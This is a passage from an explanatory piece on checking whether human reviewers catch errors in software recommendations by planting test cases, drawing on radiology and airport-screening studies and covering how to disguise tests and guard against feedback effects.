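A test fails if reviewers can recognise it. None of the radiologists reported noticing that a mammogram had been planted, but airport screeners say they sometimes detect planted threats because the threats look artificial. An office could check by showing reviewers a mix of old test files and live files and asking which were tests. If reviewers do no better than chance, the test files are disguised well enough. The office would also need to replace its test files regularly, particularly those that nearly everyone gets right.

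The hardest problem is that planting errors makes errors more common. If software is wrong in 1% of cases and the office adds planted errors to another 1% of the queue, reviewers see errors about twice as often. If this makes them more alert, the test will overstate the share of errors they normally catch. Evans and colleagues roughly tripled the share of cases with cancer, from 0.3% to 1%, but considered this too small a change to affect the radiologists. An office can check for such an effect by running tests in randomly chosen weeks and comparing how often reviewers reject live recommendations in weeks with and without tests.

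If the purpose is to keep reviewers alert, the higher error rate is an advantage. The office would run the tests permanently and accept some extra false alarms, but it could not use the results to predict how reviewers would perform if the tests stopped.

Feedback can also cause reviewers to miss real errors. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who sees threats only in planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system tells her it added nothing to the image. Similarly, a reviewer who questions a recommendation and learns that it is not a test could wrongly assume it is sound and accept it. The office should therefore have someone investigate every live recommendation that a reviewer questions, before she can withdraw her objection. Airports do this by searching the bag, and Buser and colleagues recommend that they also keep sending auditors through the checkpoint with real prohibited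 items.
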